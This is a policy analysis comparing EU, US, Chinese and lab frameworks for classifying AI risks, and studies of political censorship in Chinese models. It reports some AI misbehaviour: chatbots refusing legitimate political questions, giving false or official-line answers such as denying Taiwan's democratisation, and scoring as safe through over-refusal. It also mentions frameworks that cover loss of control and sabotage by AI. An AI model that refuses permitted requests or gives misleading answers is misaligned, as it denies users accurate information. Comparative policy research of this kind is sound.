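The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has four tiers. Each tier contains uses of AI, and the tier determines what the law requires:

| Tier | Example | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
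| Prohibited | Scoring people by their social behaviour | Nobody may sell the system or use it this way | February 2025 |
| High-risk | Sorting job applications | Risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery |
| Transparency | Chatbots and deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | August 2026 for most duties |
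| Minimal | Spam filters | No new duties | Not applicable |

Amendments passed in 2026 set the dates for the high-risk duties. Under the original law, these duties would have applied from August 2026, or from August 2027 for products.

Because the Act's tiers sort uses of AI, they cover many harms only by implication. The high-risk tier includes recruitment, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts. Discrimination is one of the main reasons for regulating AI in these fields, but it has no tier or heading of its own. GB/T 45654, by contrast, gives it nine entries. The Act will still require the maker of a recruitment system to examine its data for bias, regardless of how the system answers in tests.

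The Act applies a separate concept, "systemic risk", to general-purpose models, which developers can build into many different products. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.

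The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, the independent experts who chaired the chapter's drafting say they wrote it for about five to fifteen companies, but by some estimates hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, to consider measures other than computing power, or to state that the duties concern only risks at the frontier of capability.

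The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In 2026 the EU delayed the high-risk tier but not these duties. It therefore regulates the rarer and more speculative dangers of advanced models before most everyday high-risk uses.

Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a small firm builds a recruitment tool on a leading lab's model, the lab must address the model's systemic risks and, from December 2027, the firm must address the risks of using the tool to choose staff.

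### Four specified risks and a search for others

The Code's safety chapter names four systemic risks that every provider who signs must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for others, in roughly three steps:

1. They compile a list of risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They draw on research, past incidents and what they know about similar models.
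2. They analyse the nature and source of each risk, including how fast it could spread, whether anyone could reverse the damage, and whether it comes from the model's capabilities, its tendencies or the way people can use it.
3. They decide which of the risks are systemic and treat those like the specified four.

An appendix to the Code lists examples to consider in the first step, including major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power. The Code therefore includes many harms that a summary of its "four risks" would leave out. However, a provider may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, while it cannot drop cyber offence, one of the four, in the same way.

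After identifying a risk, the provider analyses it and decides whether it is acceptable. If not, the provider adds safeguards and starts the process again. At a minimum, it must complete this cycle before the model goes on the market. It must also run lighter tests during development and monitor the model after release.

Each provider also writes its own framework, which divides systemic risks into tiers (unrelated to the Act's four) and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. For each risk, the provider must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. NIST has no similar requirement.

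The two documents also treat uncertainty in nearly opposite ways. NIST's profile leaves out risks without an existing body of evidence. The Code invokes the precautionary principle and tells providers to consider where research and adoption are heading. A risk can therefore qualify under the Code before anyone has seen it happen, which probably explains much of the documents' difference over loss of control.

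### Usage policies and frontier safety frameworks

The labs' usage policies and frontier safety frameworks both deal with misuse, and outsiders easily confuse them. A customer who asks a chatbot for a convincing letter from a fake bank breaks the usage policy, and the company may refuse the request or close the account. The frontier framework doesn't cover this case. If a lab's own tests show that an unreleased model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, no customer has broken a rule, but the result may cross a threshold in the framework. The lab would then have to strengthen its safeguards before release.

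Usage policies cover far more kinds of harm than frontier frameworks do. They typically forbid fraud, harassment, sexual images of children, malware, stalking and election interference, most of which have no threshold in any framework. A company can also move a harm from one document to the other. For example, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and now handles it partly through its rules for customers.

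The frameworks are much narrower:

| Company | Document | Severe risks | How it sets thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, third version, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI with access to sensitive systems; automated research and development | Descriptions of capability or of how far people rely on the AI |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, second version, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" levels |
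| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research and development; misaligned models | "Tracked" and "critical" capability levels |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattack; loss of control | Scores on benchmarks |

All four cover biological and chemical weapons. All four also deal in some way with AI that acts against its developers' wishes or speeds up AI research, though their labels vary so much that matching them takes some judgement. Of the four, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation.

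Flynn and colleagues write that Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels in some areas in April 2026 to notice less extreme risks sooner. Until then, the company's framework had mostly described critical levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company also reviews large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, because such a model could do damage even if it were never released to the public.

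The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu AI's name abroad) or Alibaba Cloud. But Z.ai has a written policy of promptly telling a regulator when tests show that a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. A Chinese company can evidently have a risk threshold without publishing a framework, so outsiders cannot see which harms the threshold covers.

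### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. In 2025, OpenAI assessed GPT-5-Thinking across its three risk categories, using automated tests and then deeper evaluations, some of them by outside testers. Staff summarised the results in a Capabilities Report for the internal Safety Advisory Group.

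The group decided to treat the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Under the framework, the company could then release the model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. These included automated monitors that check conversations for dangerous biology and block some answers, and bans for users who persist. OpenAI's Preparedness Team described the safeguards in a second report, and outside specialists tried to break them before the launch.

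The advisory group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee can reverse the leadership's decision. The Future of Life Institute found no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company when a model's risk exceeds the level OpenAI considers unacceptable.

xAI links its decisions to test results more loosely. Its 2025 framework ties releases to benchmark scores but allows that a model's expected benefits may outweigh a risk that a benchmark reveals. The Future of Life Institute concluded that a bad result might not automatically lead xAI to pause.

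### How well the labs look for risks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

The median score for identifying risks was 16%. This score covered how companies classify known risks, search for unknown ones and work out the steps by which a risk could lead to harm. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 47%.

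Most companies scored near zero on the search for unknown risks. Their frameworks start with familiar categories, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and include no real process for finding new ones. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

The percentages call for some caution. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a lab that searches carefully for new risks but doesn't write about it would score low. They also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they accept that low scores may be natural in a field with so little practice.

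The near-zero scores still matter for judging omissions. If a lab had a documented process for surveying possible harms, a missing category might mean it had considered the harm and judged it minor. Without one, the lab may have started from the same short list as its competitors.

The law may change this. Providers that use the EU's Code must carry out the wider search and record and justify changes to their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fines might also lead some companies to promise less.

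## What line-by-line comparisons have found

Two research teams have compared Chinese and Western documents passage by passage, recording which risks appear in each. Both used texts published by about mid-2024, before TC260's first framework and the EU's Code of Practice. Their results are useful evidence of what the documents covered at that time, but they depend heavily on how finely each team divided the risks.

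### 24 documents, 314 categories

Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, read eight government policies and sixteen company policies. They listed every risk the documents mentioned, merged different wordings of the same risk, and sorted the results into progressively broader groups. The taxonomy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories from broadest to most specific. They coded the policies by hand because they worried that a language model might invent entries.

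Zeng and colleagues counted differently worded rules on professional advice, for example, as covering the same risks. OpenAI banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice that no qualified person had reviewed, while Google's rules for its open model Gemma banned the unlicensed practice of the same professions. Only Google also mentioned accounting and government services, so Zeng and colleagues added these as two extra categories at the lowest level. All of these risks belong to the third-level category "advice in heavily regulated industries".

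The comparison between governments uses the third level:

| Jurisdiction | Documents | Third-level categories | Risks found only there |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Data protection regulation (GDPR) and AI Act | 23 | Exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or circumstances |
| United States | President Biden's executive order of October 2023 | 20 or 16 | Displacing or disempowering workers |
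| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, ethics review and generative AI, plus TC260's technical requirements | 23 | Disrupting social order; damage to dignity, honour and reputation |

The totals are close, but they come from two European documents, one American and five Chinese. Zeng and colleagues count 20 of the 23 Chinese categories in China's 2023 generative AI measures alone. That document is therefore about as broad as the American one, or somewhat broader if the lower American figure is right.

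The European total needs careful reading because it includes the recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's purpose. The AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven categories. But that figure leaves out the GDPR, which has bound companies since 2018, so it understates how much of the European list has legal force.

The last column is also less exclusive than it looks. European countries and American states have long had defamation law, which protects reputation whether or not a machine wrote the text, so damage to reputation was "covered by other law" in the West in 2024.

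### Two slips in the counts

Zeng and colleagues write that the EU, the United States and China share seven third-level categories, but the list that follows has ten:

- automated decision-making
- unsafe autonomous operation of systems
- advice in heavily regulated industries
- unfair market practices
- misrepresentation
- violations of specific rights
- unauthorised privacy violations
- types of sensitive data
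- discriminatory activities
- other unlawful or criminal activities

My best guess is a mix-up of levels, since the first three entries belong to one second-level group and the two privacy entries belong to another, which leaves seven groups.

The study also gives two totals for the American categories, 20 in a figure's caption and 16 in the text. If the three jurisdictions share seven categories and the United States has 20, they share 35% of the American list. If they share ten and the United States has 16, they share 63%. Anyone quoting this study for how much the three governments agree should say which figures they used.

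### DeepSeek, Baidu and the Chinese rules

DeepSeek and Baidu were the only companies in the study that officially served mainland China. Zeng and colleagues checked both companies' terms against the 20 categories in the generative AI measures and report that both cover more than 90%. They found two gaps, unsafe autonomous operation and advice in heavily regulated industries, which would put coverage at 18 out of 20, or exactly 90%.

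Even those two gaps may not mean that the companies fail to cover the measures. The passage the study quotes for them, about automatic control, medical information and psychological counselling, closely resembles TC260's technical requirements and probably comes from there rather than the measures. Both companies do address the matter, through disclaimers under which users bear all the risks of relying on the service.

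Chinese law requires both companies to deal with these risks, so the high match is unsurprising. The comparison also covers only what the terms forbid customers to do, so a company could score 100% even if its model readily produces forbidden content.

A company's score also depends on which of its documents is assessed. DeepSeek's platform terms cover nearly all of the 17 third-level categories for content safety, while the licence for its downloadable model covers five in detail. The licence's rules are much shorter, and DeepSeek has no platform for policing people who run the model on their own computers.

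Some differences between Chinese and Western companies come from how Zeng and colleagues sorted the companies' rules. Only DeepSeek and Baidu have entries under "fraudulent schemes", but OpenAI's policies also address fraud, and Zeng and colleagues put those rules elsewhere in the taxonomy.

### A missing entry at Baidu

Baidu's user agreement is the only one of the 13 sets of company policies that doesn't mention child sexual abuse content, which looks alarming when taken alone.

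Baidu's agreement does not name child sexual abuse. It bans unlawful activity, as every company's policy in the study does, but this general ban doesn't present child sexual abuse as part or an example of a broader category, so "folded in" would be too generous a grade. The right grade is "covered by other law", because China's Law on the Protection of Minors forbids making, distributing or possessing obscene material about minors. Baidu's customers are barred from using its chatbot for this purpose, and the missing entry is weak evidence about how seriously the company takes the harm.

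A specific entry would still help moderators and testers know what to look for, which a ban on everything illegal doesn't do.

### Why finer categories show less agreement

All 13 sets of company policies mention harassment, a third-level category that divides into 11 narrower risks, including threats, bullying, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Cohere and DeepSeek name the most of these narrower risks, with six each.

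Suppose overlap means the number of risks that both companies name, divided by the number that at least one of them names. Two lists of six drawn from eleven must have at least one risk in common. The overlap could then be any of these, among others:

| Risks in common | Risks named by either company | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9% |
| 3 | 9 | 33% |
| 6 | 6 | 100% |

If each company had picked its six at random, they would share about three on average. The same two documents would therefore show 100% agreement when compared at the third level, but might show a third of that at the fourth.

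This happens because agreement on a narrow category guarantees agreement on the broader one above it, but not the reverse. For example, four companies get credit for the broad category "celebrating suffering," but for different rules. Cohere forbids belittling victims or violent events, Mistral forbids denying atrocities such as the Holocaust, and DeepSeek and Baidu forbid whitewashing wars of aggression. Someone could break one of these rules without breaking the others.

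Zeng and colleagues warn about this themselves, but they also say that the three governments' lists overlap significantly at the most detailed level, and they give two examples. On automated decisions, all three governments mention bias, missing human oversight and mistakes. On privacy, all three mention unauthorised access, misuse and breaches. Both examples come from categories that all three already shared, so they can't show how much the full lists agree.

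Comparing taxonomies at the finest level also skews the result. Zeng and colleagues produced 60 discrimination risks by combining every discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, and 72 privacy risks in a similar way. These 132 make up 42% of the 314. An overlap score that counted every category equally would mostly reward documents with long lists of protected groups and data types.

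*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns the taxonomy into a test for AI models, with prompts for each of the 314 categories, and scores each model by how often it refuses. When asked to decide from a person's profile whether that person qualified for financial help, most models did, although European, American and Chinese texts all treat automated decisions as a risk.

The benchmark also inherits the taxonomy's mix of values. Some of its categories, such as subverting state power, come from Chinese rules that Zeng and colleagues had themselves described as a route to censorship. A model can therefore raise its safety score by refusing political requests that many Western users would consider legitimate. The Chinese standard GB/T 45654, by contrast, penalises models that refuse too much.

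### 430 passages from two countries

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects that the two governments might usefully discuss. In April 2024, they collected 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies and read them in their original languages. They sorted 430 passages from these documents using an adapted version of AGORA, CSET's archive of AI governance documents.

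They then graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. Algorithm transparency and system reliability were among the concerns with strong or moderate overlap. So were two ideas about governance: that many kinds of organisation should take part in it, and that AI can itself improve safety. Privacy was the only category of risk with weak overlap.

The privacy result is surprising given Zeng and colleagues' study, in which privacy is one of the clearest points of agreement. The documents date from roughly the same period, so the difference probably comes from what each study measured. Zeng and colleagues recorded whether a text mentions a risk, while Siddiqui and colleagues judged how alike the two countries' concerns were. Two governments can both object to the misuse of personal data and still disagree about who is likely to misuse it. The first method is better for judging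 omissions, but I'd trust the second more for predicting whether a negotiation would make progress.

Siddiqui and colleagues also compared how the labs work. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises their finding that American labs defined dangerous capabilities and tested for them, while Chinese labs acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically.

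### What both studies leave out

Zeng and colleagues excluded frontier safety frameworks because they wanted rules on what customers must not do. A reader of their taxonomy could therefore easily conclude that Western labs worry mainly about harassment, pornography and privacy.

They also dropped the policies of Alibaba, 01.AI, Microsoft and Amazon as too general to add anything. That makes sense for building a taxonomy but not for comparing countries, because only two Chinese companies remain and both have detailed terms. A comparison that included Alibaba and 01.AI might have found shorter Chinese lists.

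Siddiqui and colleagues covered company frameworks but not the EU. Their American evidence relies heavily on Biden's order, the only American government document in the other study, so the two studies are less independent than they seem.

Neither study reports a formal score for agreement between coders. Researchers usually get one by having two people code the same passages separately, then calculating how often they agree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The AIR benchmark has such a score, 0.86, but it measures how well an automated grader agrees with people about models' answers, not whether two people would sort the same law in the same way.

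Different people might well put the same rule in different categories. Zeng and colleagues put the AI Act's rule against exploiting people's age or disability under "perpetuating harmful beliefs", in the group for hate and toxicity. I would have put it under manipulation, and someone else might choose discrimination. The choice changes which categories the EU appears to have and which it appears to share with China.

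### Findings that later documents have overturned

The clearest reversal concerns harm to workers, which the Chinese government's main document now covers more fully than the American government's. In mid-2024, Zeng and colleagues found this harm only in the American executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260's Framework 2.0, released that September, warned that AI reduces the value of labour and could sharply cut demand for traditional work.

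Sheehan and Singer also say that Framework 2.0 covers weapons and loss of human control in more detail. TC260 had earlier moved in the opposite direction, removing an item on chemical and biological weapons from a draft that came after the documents in Siddiqui and colleagues' sample. A study of Chinese views on catastrophic risk could therefore have reached quite different conclusions in early 2024, late 2024 and 2025.

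The finding about Chinese labs is also out of date in at least one case. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations have moved closer to American ones. This is a single, state-backed laboratory, and its evaluations don't show what DeepSeek or Alibaba tests for.

Zeng and colleagues counted seven binding categories for Europe before work on the Code of Practice had started. That count no longer describes what European rules require of a company, because the Code specifies four risks and the Act's high-risk duties have been delayed.

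The political categories have lasted better. The national standard lists as many risks as TC260's 2024 requirements and still starts with threats to the state.

### Newer comparisons

No newer study seems to repeat either exercise with documents from 2025 and 2026. The largest recent project, by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, used language models to code about 1,000 documents from AGORA, in a version dated March 2026. It rates each document from 1 to 3 on 24 kinds of risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that good coverage requires clear, specific references and several sentences of description, a stricter test than a mention.

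CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which researchers checked the project's coders by comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The sample was small, and the MIT team warns that the models still over-report coverage when a text uses governance language.

Attacks on AI systems, governance failures, weak performance, privacy and lack of transparency came up in the most documents. AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluing of human work and culture, concentration of power and environmental harm came up in the fewest. These counts are weak evidence about China, because most of the documents are American, in English and only proposals. AGORA also includes only texts that deal directly with AI, so a harm that only ordinary criminal or labour law covers would look absent.

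Yang (2026), in *The Complexity of U.S. Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Policy*, used software to sort 397 policy texts from 36 American states by topic and measure how close each state's regulation was to China's. Hawaii, Oklahoma and New York were closest, with California and Massachusetts also near the top. The method compares subjects rather than harms, so two laws about facial recognition could count as similar even if one restricts the police and the other helps them. Still, the differences among states are a reason to doubt that any single list can represent the United States.

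*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) is the most relevant of the newer studies because it examines whether a shared word means the same thing in different jurisdictions. Guo and Zhang measured which words appear within 15 words of each other in official texts from 2023 to 2025 from the EU, the United States and China. Their score, normalised pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance. It is 0 when the words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they only ever appear together.

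The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.52) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.38). In the Chinese texts, the closest word to *anquan* was "stability" (0.24), and the top five also included testing, rights and filing with the regulator.

If that's right, a table with "safety" ticked in all three columns would overstate agreement even more than broad categories do. But I'd be cautious about the size of the effect, because the AI Act repeats "health, safety and fundamental rights" as a stock phrase, which would raise the European score regardless of what its drafters meant. *Anquan* also means security, so the Chinese figure partly reflects mentions of security rather than safety. A fairer test would search the English texts for both "safety" and "security", and might find more discussion of national stability in the US and EU texts than Guo and Zhang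 did.

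## Political order and protection from the state

Chinese lists include damage that AI can do to the political order, while European law also covers damage that the state can do to people by using AI. Each side covers the other's concern, but less thoroughly.

### Three entries about the state

In GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China put three risks to the state at the top of the list. In CSET's translation they are:

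- "Incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system"
- "Endangering national security and national interest and harming the national image"
- "Incitement of separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability"

The standard's drafters took an existing list of banned speech and applied it to chatbots. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes nearly the same phrases from Article 4 of the 2023 Interim Measures. Most of these phrases go back to the 2016 Cybersecurity Law, which forbade people to use the internet for the purposes they describe.

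The first entry matches the Chinese crime of inciting subversion of state power. In 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to eleven years in prison for this crime. The evidence was essays and a manifesto calling for political reform, so "incitement" under this law doesn't require a call to violence.

The second entry is the broadest because almost any bad news could harm "the national image". The news need not be false, since the same group has a separate entry for "false and harmful information", which would be largely redundant if the entries about the state covered only falsehoods.

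All three fall under the heading "socialist core values", twelve values that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, freedom, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. Few Western readers would object to these, but they give a tester little guidance, so in practice the entries under the heading define what counts as a violation. Most of the group's other entries, such as terrorism and ethnic hatred, would look familiar on a Western list.

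"Social order" also means different things in different sources. Zeng and colleagues have their own category, "disrupting social order", which covers subverting state power, damaging the state's honour, inciting unlawful demonstrations and promoting cults. DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), a law firm's summary of TC260's first framework, lists "challenging traditional social order" as an ethical risk, but that risk has little to do with protest.

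### From an entry to an answer

Providers write their own test questions, so the entries could mean different things at different companies. The sample questions that a drafting body helped to write suggest how the industry interprets them. According to the China Media Project, the samples list advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power and bad foreign opinion of China as a possible risk to national security. Academic research and public art can count as terrorism or extremism. One question, about Taiwan's democratisation, is classed as undermining national unity. When Alex Colville put it to Zhipu's chatbot in 2025, it replied that no such process existed.

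Developers can train for these answers with the same methods they use against other harms. *Adversarial Alignment* (2026) describes a set-up with an attacker, an actor and a critic. The attacker is instructed to write prompts that smear China, and a model answering them should avoid the trap and "firmly hold the position of your motherland". Its definition of unsafe content includes anything that violates China's ideology or core socialist values. A Western lab could change that definition and use much the same procedure to stop a model from helping someone build a bomb.

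Pan and Xu ran the most careful test of the results. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that censors had removed from social media. They put all the questions to nine models, four of them Chinese, in 100 separate conversations per model. Most of the models dated from 2023, but DeepSeek's and GPT-4o were from 2025.

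When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of them, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The non-Chinese models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals from the comparison.

The Chinese and non-Chinese models differed less clearly in accuracy. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, but the rate for Baichuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the 6% to 10% range of the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, did not mention the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet according to law.

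Regulation might not be the only cause of the refusals. Chinese training data reflects decades of censorship, so a model might know less about a banned subject. To test this, Pan and Xu also asked their questions in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The gap between the two groups also shrank a good deal on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against a general technical weakness in the Chinese models.

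The tested version of ChatGLM came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the later Chinese models. That fits the regulatory explanation, but one early model with academic origins is weak evidence. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish cause.

Pan and Xu cite more direct evidence that regulators press companies on this. In a 2025 campaign, according to the CAC's own account, companies including the security firm 360 improved their models' ability to block politically sensitive and pornographic content.

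Newer models behave less uniformly. For *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked current models hundreds of questions on behalf of Vals AI, a company that tests AI. When asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes". Other Chinese models sometimes criticised the Chinese government, and some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated its positions. The same month, CBS News reported in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* that Alibaba's Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

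DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, but Ozerov found that other recent Chinese models rarely did so and often endorsed the official position instead. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift in models that handle images. This may be partly because the filing test limits refusals on many subjects. The shift makes censorship harder for users to notice, because an answer that follows the official line looks like an ordinary answer.

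Most models, including American ones, also gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, but the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Telling a model that a company in the United States was using it generally made its answers less favourable to China. An account's location may have less effect. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes three Chinese chatbots that kept strictly to Beijing's positions when the account location was set to New York and the language to Simplified Chinese.

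Ozerov also had Chinese models work as coding agents, and their lean was typically weaker. So a company that uses one to fix software may see little of this lean, though its Chinese-speaking customers could see a lot of it.

### Elections, falsehood and foreign influence

Western lists also cover harms to political life. NIST has an Information Integrity category, the labs ban election interference, and the AI Act classifies as high-risk any system intended to influence an election or how people vote.

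Chinese and Western taxonomies are most alike on foreign influence. TC260's first framework has an entry on "cognitive warfare", which includes using AI to spread fake news and to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. An American official could accept most of that entry but would probably disagree about who is responsible.

The resemblance is weaker when the information is accurate. Suppose a chatbot accurately summarises evidence that a senior official took bribes, and the summary spreads widely a week before an important vote. NIST's category doesn't cover the summary, because it is accurate. Under the Chinese standard, the summary might count as harming the national image or social stability, and its accuracy would not exempt it.

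Rules against election interference protect voters' ability to remove a government, while the Chinese entries protect the existing political system and the party that runs it. A government can itself break a rule against election interference, for instance by using fake accounts to discourage its opponents' supporters from voting. Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy groups both kinds of rule under "political usage", which includes "deterring democratic participation" and "disrupting social order". A model that discouraged people from joining a peaceful march could be following the rule against disrupting social order, but some readers would class its response as deterring democratic participation.

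These differences can distort safety scores. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark on information operations, found that Chinese models complied with fewer requests than most Western ones, which looks like better safety. To check, the researchers added 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. A model screening for falsehood should have treated these like other political topics.

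Compliance dropped by less than 10 percentage points in ten of the nineteen models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the claims about China (83%) than with benign ones (70%). The researchers concluded that censorship accounted for part of the two Chinese labs' results. Without that extra check, a model that avoids Chinese politics altogether would get credit for resisting propaganda.

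### What the AI Act forbids

The AI Act's prohibited tier contains the clearest Western statement that a state may be the one doing harm. Three of its bans matter most here:

| Practice | What the Act bans | What it leaves legal |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Rating people over time by their behaviour or personality, if they then suffer in an unrelated area of life or out of proportion to what they did | Assessments for a specific lawful purpose, such as ordinary credit checks |
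| Predicting crime by individuals | Estimating a person's risk of offending solely from a profile or personality traits | Helping people assess a suspect on the basis of facts already linked to a crime |
| Live biometric identification | Police use in publicly accessible places to identify people as they pass | Searches for certain victims and missing people, for suspects in listed serious crimes, or to stop an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack |

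The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring applies to companies as well as governments. China's social credit system, which many people associate with social scoring, consists mostly of blacklists and company records and has no single national score for each citizen. Its best-known penalty stops people who defy court judgments from buying plane and fast-train tickets. An AI system that selected people for this penalty based on their general behaviour would be close to what the Act prohibits.

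The biometric ban, by contrast, applies only to law enforcement. A shop that scans its customers' faces is subject to data protection law but not to this ban.

Police can use one of the exceptions only if a national law allows it. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an urgent case, they may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

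The ban covers only live identification, so it doesn't apply to police who record a crowd and identify the faces later. The Act treats systems used this way as high-risk, but the duties that follow don't apply until December 2027, although Europe's data protection rules for police already do. In March 2025, Hungary changed its law so that police could use facial recognition to find people who attended banned gatherings, including Budapest Pride. Digital rights groups argued that this broke the AI Act. Whether it did depends partly on how quickly the police compare the images, though that speed makes little difference to someone deciding whether to attend.

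The Act also exempts AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private contractor. An intelligence service could therefore run the same face-matching software that the Act bars the police from using. If the police then borrowed it for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply.

The exemption exists because EU treaties leave national security to the member states, but it removes some of the most powerful users of surveillance from the list. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights cover part of this gap, so the right grade for abuse by intelligence services is "covered by other law", though these services face much weaker public scrutiny than the police. Member states also decide whether regulators can fine public authorities.

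American lists are less specific. NIST's framework mentions threats to civil liberties but does not specify who poses them. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test and assess AI that significantly affects people's rights, but exempts national security systems. Company policies cover some of what these documents leave out. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited social scoring and predicting crimes from personal traits alone. They also required OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence work, so protection against the state depended partly on a private company's judgement.

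### What Chinese rules protect people from

Chinese law gives people real protection against companies. GB/T 45654 requires providers to get consent before training on personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information. Users must be able to stop a provider from training on what they type, and the setting should take no more than four clicks to reach. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gave China a general privacy statute when the United States had no federal one.

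Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, forbid companies from using customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. They also require delivery platforms to consider workers' rights when an algorithm sets their pay and schedules.

The standard's nine entries on discrimination include occupation and region of origin, which many Western lists omit and which are common grounds for prejudice in China. They don't name political opinion or sexual orientation, both of which are in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The standard's catch-all for other discrimination could cover both, but it sets no minimum number of test questions for either. Omitting political opinion is consistent with other parts of the list, which treat some opinions as harms.

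Facial recognition is the clearest example of whom the rules restrain. In 2019 a law professor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for requiring visitors to scan their faces, and the courts ordered the park to delete his data. Under regulations in force since June 2025, a business can't make face scans the only option if another way of checking identity would work. The regulations also ban anyone from installing the equipment in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets, and require organisations that hold data on at least 100,000 faces to register with the authorities.

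The same regulations allow facial recognition in public places where it is necessary for public security, with a sign telling people about it. Public security is the main justification for the cameras in China, while in Europe police use for that purpose is subject to the strictest ban, with exceptions.

China's privacy law also formally binds the state. Government bodies must act within their legal powers and collect no more data than their duties require, but they do not have to inform people when doing so would obstruct those duties. If an agency breaks the rules, a higher agency or the department responsible for data protection orders it to stop. The EU relies on independent data protection authorities and courts, which can rule against the governments that fund them.

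Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang and reported in 2019 that a data platform there flagged people for investigation on grounds such as using too much electricity. This is close to the individual crime prediction that the AI Act now forbids. A Chinese taxonomy would need an entry for this harm to address it seriously.

Neither the 26 risks in TC260's first framework nor the 31 in GB/T 45654 include such an entry. The standard wouldn't cover a police force's internal system anyway. In the principles of Framework 3.0, TC260 makes developers, service providers and users responsible for safety, and gives the government the job of supervising them.

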